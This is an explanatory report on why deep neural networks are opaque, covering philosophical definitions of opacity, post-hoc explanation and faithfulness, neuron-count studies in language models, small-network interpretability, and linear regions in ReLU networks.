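# Why deep neural networks are hard to explain: size, nonlinearity and adversarial examples

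## What it means to say that a network is opaque

A deep neural network is a computer model that learns from examples to turn inputs into outputs, such as a photograph into the name of an animal. These networks recognise speech, screen medical scans and write chatbot replies. Researchers, regulators and users often call them opaque, or "black boxes", meaning that even a competent person with full access to a network cannot say why it gives the answers it does. People have blamed the quantity of numbers inside a network, the nonlinear way those numbers combine, inner components without an obvious meaning, and the ease with which tiny changes to an input can change the answer. Whether any of these properties justifies the claim depends on what exactly is supposed to be opaque and what would count as an explanation.

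### From one unit to a network

The smallest working part of a network is the unit, also called a neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds one further number, the bias. It then passes the sum through a fixed function, the activation function. In many networks this is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. For a unit with three inputs:

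activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Suppose the inputs are the brightness of three pixels, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, the weights are 2, −1.5 and 3, and the bias is −0.2. The sum is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2. ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the unit's activation, the value it takes on this input, is 0.2. If the second pixel brightens to 0.9, the activation drops to 0.05. If it brightens again to 1.0, the sum is −0.1, which ReLU replaces with 0. The first increase lowered the activation by 0.15, but the second, equal increase lowered it by only 0.05. Even a single unit is therefore nonlinear. The effect of changing an input depends on the current values of the inputs, so their effects do not simply add up.

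A layer is a row of units that all read the same inputs, each with its own weights. The activations of one layer become the inputs of the next, and a network is deep if it has several layers, called hidden layers, between input and output. The last layer usually gives one score for each possible answer. Without activation functions, all the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and for a given layout of units they determine everything the network computes. Even a small network that reads handwritten digits from 784 pixels, through two layers of 100 units and a final layer of 10, has 89,610 parameters.

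Nobody picks these numbers by hand. Training starts from random values, measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers (the measure is the loss function) and nudges every parameter in the direction that makes the loss smaller:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

If the unit above should have output 0.5 instead of 0.2, the loss, measured as the squared difference, is 0.09. At a learning rate of 0.1, one correction changes the weights to 2.03, −1.452 and 3.012 and the bias to −0.14. The unit now outputs about 0.316 for the same pixels, and the loss falls to about 0.034. Real training repeatedly corrects all the parameters at once, usually using a small batch of examples each time. This procedure is called gradient descent, where the gradient is the full list of slopes.

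### Open to inspection and still opaque

Anyone who has the parameters can inspect all of this arithmetic, and the parameters of some very large models are public. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published the full weights of its model Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, for anyone to download, as Lv reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026). With enough hardware and patience, someone could print every number and follow a single output through every multiplication. The printout would be a complete record of what the model computed, but it would not by itself explain why the model gave that answer.

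In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel examines the opacity that troubles even skilled people who built the system themselves. Creel sets aside two other kinds: a company or government may conceal how its system works, which disclosure would fix, and users may lack the training to follow what they see, which education would fix. Creel traces the builders' difficulty to what Jenna Burrell, who had drawn similar distinctions in 2016, called a "mismatch between mathematical optimization in high-dimensionality" and reasoning on a human scale. For example, given a neural network's weights and a new image, an observer could trace the response of thousands of units and correctly predict the final classification, yet still be unable to say why the network got the image right, how much each unit contributed, or why another network sorts the same images differently.

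*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), a paper about programs that simulate physical or social processes, gave a definition of opacity before deep networks became common. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially opaque if the person, being the kind of creature they are, could never know them all. Opacity is thus a relation between a process and a knower, so a process that is opaque to humans need not be opaque to every kind of knower.

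The weakness of this definition is the word "relevant". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that one can divide a computation into elements of any size. If the elements are single additions, no human could know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. If they are a few large stages, a scientist may well know every one, and then the simulation is not opaque. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition was also written with simulations in mind, but it fits networks better than the older one does. Someone who had memorised every multiplication in an image classifier would know all its elements, on the finest way of counting them, but might still not know why it classified a cat as a dog.

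### Why this output, and why these parameters

A network can be opaque in two ways. When a bank's network turns down a loan, the applicant may want to know what in the application led to the decision. If experts who inspect the trained network cannot in general say why it gives a certain output for a certain input, the network is inference-opaque ("inference" means running a trained model). One could also ask how the records of past borrowers produced a network with these parameters. If experts cannot say that, the network is training-opaque.

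A model can be training-opaque without being inference-opaque. In a network with only two parameters, anyone can see how it gets from input to output, yet each parameter is the result of perhaps thousands of small corrections, and the same examples in a different order could have produced a different value. Training in small batches is therefore enough to make a model of any size training-opaque, if the order of the batches affects the result. (Some algorithms learn step by step but provably reach the same result in any order, so this does not apply to them.) By contrast, a simple spam filter stores how often each word appears in spam, and a clerk could recompute any of its numbers from the data, in any order. Inference-opacity, in turn, does not depend on how the parameters were produced. If a random draw happened to produce exactly the parameters that another network had reached by long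 training, the two networks would be equally easy or hard to read.

An engineer could log the starting values and the order of the batches, then rerun the training step by step. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that training would remain opaque even with such full access. They use "learning opacity" to mean a failure to understand how the weights move during training and what large-scale patterns result, and they attribute it to features that training shares with complex systems in nature.

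One of these is sensitivity to the starting point. They illustrate it with a rule from population biology, xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ), which gives 0.530 after ten rounds if started at 0.51 but 0.996 if started at 0.52. In networks, the method for drawing the random starting weights matters more than their exact values. Stein and Raidl cite He and colleagues, who changed a single parameter of the distribution and found that one version of a network learned its task while the other never converged, and Glorot and Bengio, who found that test error differed by up to 12% between methods. Another feature is feedback. The correction to each weight depends on the current values of all the others, and changing that weight affects their next corrections. Researchers have no tractable theory of how the weights change in realistic networks, so they generalise from experiments, with the usual risks of statistical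 inference.

The content and order of the training data matter too. Stein and Raidl cite, for example, an experiment in which Koh and Liang altered one training image so slightly that a person could not see the difference. The network trained on the altered set classified 16 of 30 test images differently, which nobody could have foreseen by looking over the training set.

This makes a good case that experts often cannot anticipate how training will go, but it is weaker on the causes. Stein and Raidl say only that feedback might be one reason the theory is missing, and they concede that the evidence on starting weights depends on what counts as a small change. They conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, since a learning process without these features would no longer be the same kind of learning. Even if they are right, the finished network may still be readable. Biologists learned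 a great deal about how the eye works without a record of the mutations that led to it. Better knowledge of training would probably help people read trained networks, as Stein and Raidl expect, but the two problems are separate, and from here on this report deals with inference-opacity.

### Transparency, and explanation after the fact

There are two ways to reduce inference-opacity, and people often confuse them. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls them transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency means that people understand the mechanism itself. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the model's behaviour that a separate procedure produces after training, without changing the mechanism.

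Lipton finds three things that people have meant by transparency:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a branch in a medical decision tree stands for "diastolic blood pressure over 150".
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will arrive at a unique solution. This has more to do with training-opacity.

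A large deep network is not simulatable, and deep learning offers no general guarantees about where training will end. But Lipton denies that simpler kinds of model are inherently transparent. A long enough list of rules can be harder to work through than a compact network. The weights of a linear model, which just adds up weighted inputs, can look meaningful but mislead. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

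Post-hoc explanations take many forms. Attribution methods score each input feature for its share in one output, and these scores form a saliency map when drawn over an image. Other methods fit a small linear model to the network's outputs near one input, or show the examples that the network represents as most similar to that input. Some train a second model to explain the output in words. These methods are attractive because they don't require giving up an accurate model. Lipton observes that post-hoc explanations are also the only kind people give of themselves. The process by which a person makes a decision may be distinct from the process by which they later explain it.

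The comparison is only partly reassuring. Krening and colleagues built a system, described by Lipton, in which one model learned to choose actions and another turned the first model's internal state into remarks about strategy. They trained the second model to match human players' explanations, so it could succeed completely by sounding like a human player, even if its remarks had little to do with what had driven the actions.

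The missing quality is faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. It doesn't depend on whether the explanation is plausible or whether the model's reasons are good. If a network labels a picture "cow" because of the grass, a faithful explanation points to the grass, and one that outlines the cow is wrong even if it looks sensible. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to use leaves out part of the computation. These omissions matter if they mislead the person who relies on the explanation.

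### The argument from expressiveness

The most ambitious case against explaining networks starts from what makes them useful. Its first half stands in the opening lines of Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that gave adversarial examples their name (inputs that someone has changed very slightly, by deliberate search, so that the network's answer changes although a person sees no relevant difference). Written out, the argument goes:

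1. Deep networks succeed because they are expressive: they can represent a very wide range of functions, and so can capture intricate patterns in data.
2. The same expressiveness causes them to learn solutions that people cannot interpret.
3. Therefore explanations added after training must fail.

Szegedy and colleagues assert the two premises almost in these words, but they do not draw the conclusion. They later acknowledge that methods that inspect a network as a whole can help explain its decisions, for instance by identifying the parts of an image that led to a correct classification.

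The second premise is also stronger in their abstract than in their introduction. In the introduction they write that the computation "can be difficult to interpret", and they attribute this to training discovering it automatically rather than to expressiveness. A highly expressive network can represent simple functions as well as complicated ones, and even a huge network can compute a plain weighted sum. Expressiveness makes uninterpretable solutions possible, but explaining why a network learns one requires another factor, such as the difficulty of the task or the way training searches for a solution.

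The argument also needs a further premise to reach its conclusion. "Uninterpretable" in the second premise most naturally means that the network isn't transparent, so people cannot follow its mechanism. The conclusion is about post-hoc explanation, which doesn't require people to follow the mechanism. The missing premise is that no account short enough for a person to grasp can be faithful enough to be worth having. Size, nonlinearity, meaningless hidden units and adversarial examples matter here as possible grounds for believing it. This premise could hold for some explanations and fail for others. For example, it might be impossible to summarise a network's behaviour as a whole but still possible to explain faithfully what in a particular image decided the network's output.

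## Whether the number of parameters is enough to make a model opaque

A large language model, a network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it, has billions of parameters, far more than anyone can keep in mind. Size is therefore the most obvious explanation for its opacity, but the network is also nonlinear and its hidden units are unlabeled, so it is hard to tell which of these properties makes it opaque. Removing one of them may not settle the question, because the others could keep the network opaque even if the removed property had contributed.

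### Making a transparent model bigger

To test whether a property is enough to make a model opaque, philosophers of science add only that property to a model that everyone agrees is transparent. If the model becomes opaque, the property is sufficient.

A small decision tree is one possible starting point. It consists of nested questions, such as "Is the object red?" and then "Is it a cylinder?", and it might answer 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. Another is a small Naive Bayes classifier, the kind of model behind the simple spam filter described earlier. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, it adds up one number for each word in the review:

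score = log(P(positive) / P(negative)) + Σ log(P(word | positive) / P(word | negative))

A score above zero means "positive". If "excellent" is four times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, it adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the score. If "dull" is three times as common in negative reviews, it subtracts about 1.10.

Longer reviews need longer explanations. A positive review of 50 words might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and the explanation is that the four outweigh the two. At 100 words it is eight against four, which is still manageable. At the same rate, an essay of 5,000 words has 400 positive words and 200 negative ones, and nobody can hold 600 words in short-term memory. Sometimes a few words carry most of the weight and a shorter list will do, but nothing guarantees this. A decision tree with a million nested questions would also be too long for a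 reader to keep in mind. By this test, size is sufficient for inference-opacity, but it is not sufficient for training-opacity, since the clerk from the spam-filter example could still redo any single count.

The example doesn't quite show that the number of parameters is to blame, though, because it was the review that grew. A Naive Bayes model with a vocabulary of a million words has millions of parameters, but it uses only about 50 of its word scores on a 50-word review, and a person can check those. Lipton draws the same distinction for decision trees, where the number of questions in the whole tree can grow much faster than the number on the path to any one answer. A balanced tree with 20 questions on each path contains more than a million questions in total. A person could follow one decision through it but couldn't take in the whole tree.

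Lipton's point about long rule lists also applies to linear models. A linear model with 100,000 weights takes more steps to work through than a network of a dozen units. How much work is "reasonable" for a person is subjective, but Lipton expects the uncertainty to span only a few orders of magnitude because human capacity is so limited. A model that uses billions of parameters to make a prediction exceeds any plausible limit.

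There is some direct evidence that people make more mistakes when calculations are longer. In a user study, *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), participants worked out by hand a model's output for one input and then for a slightly changed one. Their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose for decision trees, but showed no clear trend for logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability) and small neural networks. Some participants may not have understood the tasks for the latter two kinds of model, which also differed so much in their numbers of operations that it is hard to separate the effect of length from that of model type.

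A large model's size rules out a complete explanation that a person can hold in mind, but it doesn't by itself rule out a short, faithful one. Naive Bayes, for example, adds up the contributions of individual words, so someone could report that the words about the acting contributed +9 and the words about the plot −4, and these subtotals would be exact. Exact subtotals aren't guaranteed for a neural network, because it doesn't simply add up the contributions of its inputs.

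### Small networks that resist explanation

Whether a model must be large to be opaque is a separate question. The same line of philosophical work proposes a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque. If so, nonlinearities and unlabelled hidden units would make a model inference-opaque only in large numbers. The hypothesis is based on a look through the literature that found no small opaque models, which is weak evidence if few people have tried to understand small models completely.

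*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes attempts by researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to explain tiny networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest network has ten parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to pick the smaller one. Its choice depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the two coefficients are fixed within each of six wedges of the input plane. In four wedges, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, they are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network errs only in a thin sliver where the two inputs are almost the same. The researchers deduced from the parameters that this sliver covers about 1 case in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate they measured.

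They also "more-or-less" understood a network with 32 parameters. The next network they studied closely has 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers, carries 16 activations forward from each number to the next, and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what five of its 16 units do. One holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. They used the same idea to build a 22-unit network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 units in the trained network have denser connections, and the researchers could not match most of the trained network's units to those in their own version.

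Under the demanding standard ARC sets in *AlgZoo*, an explanation must let someone calculate the network's accuracy from its structure. In practice, this calculation must work as well as running the network on random lists with the same amount of computing. A person could trace how the network handles one list with a calculator, in fewer than 3,000 multiplications, but that wouldn't explain why the network handles it that way. For about two thirds of the units, nobody can yet say what the traced numbers are for.

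The 432-parameter network is about 200 times smaller than the simple digit reader described earlier. If it counts as small, then by ARC's standard a small model can be hard to explain, which counts against the hypothesis. Calling it large because people have failed to understand it would make "small" mean "small enough to understand", and the hypothesis would be true by definition. The safest conclusion is that size is one way to make a model opaque, and that even a few hundred densely connected parameters can be hard to explain.

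### Many arrangements of the same network

More units also mean more networks that look different but compute the same thing. Suppose a network has two hidden units, A and B, and its output is 2A + 5B. Swapping the units, along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, gives 5B + 2A, which is the same number for every input. A layer of n units has n! (n factorial) such arrangements, so a layer of ten has 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800. The digit reader, with its two layers of 100 units, has (100!)² arrangements, a number with 316 digits. Shuffling individual weights instead of whole units would generally change what the network computes.

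Units with the ReLU activation function allow a further change. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same. This works for any positive factor, so each arrangement has infinitely many variants.

It is therefore hard to tell from two lists of parameters whether the networks behave alike, or to apply an explanation of one network to another, because knowing what unit 37 does in one doesn't reveal what unit 37 does in the other. This is hardly an obstacle to reading a single network, just as a recipe is no harder to follow if the cook could have listed the ingredients in another order. Being able to rescale units can even help, as when ARC's researchers made their smallest network easier to analyse by rescaling its units so that every input weight became 1 or −1.

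### How many neurons matter at once

If a network is hard to understand because its list of parameters is too long to follow, the total number of parameters is a poor measure of the difficulty. The number of parts that affect an answer at once would be a better measure. In November 2026, two groups of researchers measured this for language models and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

Most language models today are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers contain units of the kind described earlier, which are what interpretability researchers usually mean by neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, the MLP layers are divided into blocks called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few experts for each token.

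In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, the experts that the router picks in a layer contain 4,096 neurons. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations, set the other 92.2% to zero, and measured the loss, which is higher when a language model gives less probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss rose by 2.9%. If it had started at 2.0, for example, a rise of that size would lower the typical probability of the right token from 13.5% to about 12.8%.

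This experiment covered one model. To see what happens as models grow, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reversed the procedure. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and looked for the smallest share of neurons that would keep a model within that limit. It tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, of which 17 were dense (without separate experts) and six were mixtures of experts. The share fell with size in all four dense families, for example from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

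| Family | Parameters | Increase in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

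The two results are compatible, because the share measures how much of a network someone can ignore and the count measures how much is left to read. For a person, the count matters more. The film-review explanation broke down at a few hundred words, and even the smallest Gemma model needs 14,000 neurons to predict a single token. The Goodfire figure of 320 is per layer, and such models have dozens of layers, so their totals also run into the thousands. But the count grew much more slowly than the number of parameters in every family. If difficulty rose in proportion to parameters, the largest Gemma model would be 100 times harder to read than the smallest, but its list of neurons is about 20 times longer.

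The group also objects to how Goodfire counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert, a block that processes every token regardless of routing, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. If its neurons count as kept, the model used about 18% of its active neurons, more than twice the 7.8% in the headline result. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough to keep the loss within the same limit. The objection is sound, but most of the active neurons are still dispensable on any given token.

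It is less clear how far a result from a mixture of experts applies to dense models. Herbst, Wermter and Lee found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that neurons in experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in dense models do, and that the gap widens as the router picks a smaller part of the model. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai traced much of the neurons' apparent selectivity to the way the router had sorted the tokens, though they have not run this check on Goodfire's model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether any of this holds for their unpublished designs, but expects at least some of it to carry over.

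Both measurements probably understate what a full explanation would have to cover, because they count only MLP neurons and leave the attention layers running as normal. The average loss could also rise only slightly while predictions on a few tokens get much worse, and those might be the tokens someone most wants explained.

### Parts a model cannot do without

Some other experiments test which parts of a model are necessary. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that language models collapse suddenly when researchers disable a small set of critical neurons. This shows that the models need those neurons, but not that the neurons are enough to explain what the models do. A computer also stops working when someone cuts its power cable, and the cable explains very little of what the computer does.

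*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that a model's design is a better predictor than its size of how hard it is to analyse. Venkatesh compared three models from the Pythia family with three from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 160 million to 7 billion parameters, and counted how many attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) had to be removed before a model lost 80% of its performance on a task. On recalling simple facts, Pythia-1.4B lost that much after 50 removals, and the similarly sized Qwen2.5-1.5B after one. On continuing a repeated sequence, the numbers were 22 and 6. Venkatesh attributes the difference to Qwen2.5's design, in which groups of heads share some of their components.

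The families also differ in their training data and methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges, so the design may not be the cause. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive head is in the first layer both for recalling facts and for working out which of two people received something. Many tasks could depend on a head that early, so it may not be where the model does either one. Still, the results show that difficulty need not rise steadily with size, at least on this measure.

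Individual facts seem to be more spread out. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally relate to that fact. A list of them is still long, but its relevance makes it much better than a long list of meaningless neurons.

### Whether the count overstates the difficulty

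A raw parameter count can overstate how much there is to understand, because some parameters may not matter to what the model does. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study connections that are irrelevant or even harmful to what a model does. Such connections can arise because a model passes many signals through a channel with limited room, which links unrelated signals. In an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found many connections that went unused across millions of tokens. If researchers could reliably identify all of these connections, they could delete them and study a sparser model. Until then, the connections make the model harder to interpret, because a large but unused connection looks just like one that matters.

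A network may also contain fewer working parts than neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, cites a Goodfire method for splitting a model's parameters into simpler components, which yielded fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were neurons. But a count below hundreds of thousands can still be far too large for a person to follow. Pruning can also leave too many parameters. Researchers can sometimes remove 19 out of every 20 with little loss of performance, but that still leaves 50,000 in a network that had a million.

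Another reply is that extra size adds detail rather than confusion. The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) describes training versions of one image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and finding all of them broadly legible. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has several for particular kinds of car. Whether single neurons have readable meanings is disputed, but if this holds more widely, a bigger network is like a longer encyclopaedia. Nobody can hold it all in mind, but a reader can look up one entry without understanding the rest. This helps with questions about a particular neuron, but less with a decision that draws on 286,000 of them.

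Some questions about a large network have answers much shorter than the network itself. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 800 million parameters, tends to get stuck in loops when it reasons at length, and with a limit of 4,096 tokens it solved only 15.4% of a set of 500 maths problems. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, raised this to between 39.0% and 45.5% by retraining between 140 and 139,750 chosen weights. Retraining 1,398 weights at random positions gave only 16.3%. The successful edits concentrated on one channel in each of the first three layers, and Syed found that adding three fixed lists of numbers to the model's internal signals worked as well as an edit confined to those channels. So a change that looked like thousands of separate adjustments had a very short description, although that description explains only how to stop the loops and not how the model solves the problems.

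### Readers other than people

Short-term memory limits people, but software can get through much longer lists. Under Humphreys' definition, a network can be opaque to people but clear to another system, and this is no longer only theoretical. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a short description of each one. Given only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents can repeat this for far more neurons than any team of people could examine.

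A bolder claim is that AI systems can read parameters directly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the edit that Syed set out to match, changing 131,072 of the small model's weights without any training. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the model's score on the maths problems reportedly rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The people who ran this demonstration took it as a sign that language models will soon optimise networks by reasoning about their weights. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6 Astra had examined the small model's answers, confirmed that looping was a problem, generated short texts with and without repetition, and used the difference in the model's activations to decide how to change the weights. They conclude that it acted "like a clever researcher" using known techniques. This is impressive, but people do the same kind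 of experimenting, and it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra could read the weights directly.

Even a perfect machine reader would not make a network transparent to people. They would see only its report, a post-hoc explanation that has to be short enough to use and faithful enough to trust. The machine reader is usually another large network, so its own reasons are open to the same doubts. It is still useful, because checking an explanation is often easier than finding one. A person who could never have picked out one neuron among hundreds of thousands can take the machine reader's description of it, write a few sentences that should activate it, and see whether they do.

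When a network replaces a person, it also matters how opaque the person was. Suppose that, by coincidence, every patient with sleep apnoea whom a doctor has seen also had bushy eyebrows. The doctor now diagnoses sleep apnoea in a new patient with bushy eyebrows. The patient suspects that the eyebrows influenced the diagnosis more than the symptoms did. The doctor may sincerely deny this and be wrong, since people's reports about their own reasons are often unreliable. A brain scan couldn't settle the matter either. Some philosophers conclude that networks are less opaque than people, because every step of a network's computation is explicit and could be printed out. Lipton also observes that humans show none of the forms of transparency that people ask of models.

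But such a printout would explain a diagnosis no better than a record of billions of firing brain cells. People also share concepts with the doctor and can ask follow-up questions, which helps even if the answers are imperfect. Access to a network does allow a controlled experiment. An investigator can edit the eyebrows out of the photograph, rerun the same network with nothing else changed, and repeat this for a thousand patients. Nobody can do that with the doctor, who will remember the first photograph when shown the second.

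## How nonlinearity and depth limit what a local explanation can say

A local explanation accounts for one output on one input, and most attributions are local. For example, editing the eyebrows out of one photograph shows how they affected one diagnosis. Whether the result applies to the next patient depends on how the network combines input features. In a linear model, a local explanation is also a global one, because changing a feature by a given amount has the same effect on the output for every input. In a nonlinear network, the explanation may stop being true for a slightly different input.

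### Why linear layers collapse and ReLU layers do not

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a network that has 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and one output. It has 1,023,001 parameters. If the units have no activation functions, two neighbouring layers always reduce to one:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

Here x is the list of inputs, W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices (grids of numbers) of the two layers, and b₁ and b₂ are their biases. The right-hand side is a single layer with weights W₂W₁. Merging the output layer in the same way leaves 20 weights and one bias. Those 21 numbers are a complete explanation, so nobody has to read the million parameters. If the weight on income is 0.3, one more unit of income raises the score by 0.3 for every applicant, whatever else is in the application.

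Activation functions prevent this collapse, even in a network with only two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

Without ReLU, this would reduce to y = 2 − x₁ − x₂. With ReLU, it computes "exclusive or" on inputs of 0 and 1, which means that the output is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
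| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

No linear model can compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, is 1, and outputs 0 otherwise. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 has to add 1 to the output when x₂ is 0 and subtract 1 when x₂ is 1, and a single fixed weight can't do both.

The inputs can also take values in between, and then the output depends on which units are active:

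| Sum of the inputs | Active units | Output | Slope in x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| between 0 and 1 | h₁ | x₁ + x₂ | +1 |
| above 1 | h₁ and h₂ | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | −1 |

An attribution that measures importance by slope gives x₁ a score of +1 at the input (0.5, 0.3) and −1 at (0.8, 0.6). Both scores are correct, but neither holds everywhere. At (0.5, 0.3) the output is 0.8, and the slope correctly predicts that raising x₁ by 0.1 will give 0.9. It also predicts that raising x₁ by 0.4 will give 1.2, but the output is then 0.8 again. Scoring x₁ by setting it to 0 has the same problem, because this lowers the output by 1 at (1, 0) and raises it by 1 at (1, 1).

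Averaging the slopes makes the explanation worse. If both inputs range evenly from 0 to 1, the slope is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so it averages to zero. The best-fitting linear model also gives both inputs a weight of zero. Anyone relying on either result would conclude that neither input matters, although together they fully determine the output.

### How many regions a network has

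A linear region is a connected part of the input space, as large as possible, on which the network acts as a single linear function. The exclusive-or network has three such regions, separated by the lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ + x₂ = 1. A local explanation based on slopes is exact within one region but may be wrong outside it, so the number of regions is a natural measure of how much the explanation leaves out.

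Each region corresponds to a pattern of active and inactive units, so a network with N hidden units has at most 2^N regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) shows that how close a network can get to this limit depends on its depth. With two inputs and 40 units in a single hidden layer, a network can have at most 821 regions. If the same 40 units are arranged in four layers of ten, some choice of weights gives at least 875,000 regions, according to a formula proved in the paper.

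Depth has this effect because a layer can fold its input. The exclusive-or network outputs 0.5 whether its inputs add up to 0.5 or 1.5, so anything a later layer does with 0.5 happens in both cases. Suppose the output y becomes both inputs of a second copy of the network. As x₁ + x₂ goes from 0 to 2, y rises to 1 and falls back to 0, so the second copy's output rises and falls twice. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten copies have only 20 hidden units in total, but their final output has 1,024 pieces over that range, and its slope in x₁ alternates between +512 and −512. A single layer of 20 units can produce at most 21 pieces along a straight line. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives a similar construction with four units per layer that produces 4ᴸ pieces with L layers.

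These networks were designed to have many regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, studied how many regions ordinary networks have. They proved that along a line through the input space of a randomly initialised network, the average number of regions grows in proportion to the number of units, not exponentially with depth. A unit adds a boundary wherever its weighted sum crosses its threshold, and random weights rarely make the sum rise and fall enough to cross it many times.

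Training did not change the number of regions much. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, until they classified 95–98% of test images correctly. The number of regions along a line started very close to the number of units, dipped early in training and then recovered, always staying within a small factor of its starting value. They also took a network designed to have exponentially many regions and found that adding a little random noise to its parameters destroyed most of those regions. Montúfar and colleagues had already pointed out that a small enough change in the parameters preserves every region, so randomly drawn parameters have some chance of producing a very large number of regions, though they conceded that this chance may be tiny.

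A harder task might force a network to use more of its capacity. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), the same researchers trained a network with 96 hidden units to memorise random labels for random points in a plane, a task that should favour having many regions. Their theory predicted about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions before training. The number grew during training, but only by a small factor.

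This is good evidence that ordinary networks are less intricate than the theoretical maximum suggests, though the counts cover only lines and planes. For whole input spaces, Hanin and Rolnick proved an upper bound of roughly the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, divided by a factorial. This formula applies only when the units outnumber the inputs. The small digit reader described earlier has 784 inputs and 200 hidden units, so its bound returns to 2²⁰⁰, a number with 61 digits. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that counting linear regions exactly is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer. They also found that researchers use several definitions of a linear region that are not equivalent, so published counts may not be comparable.

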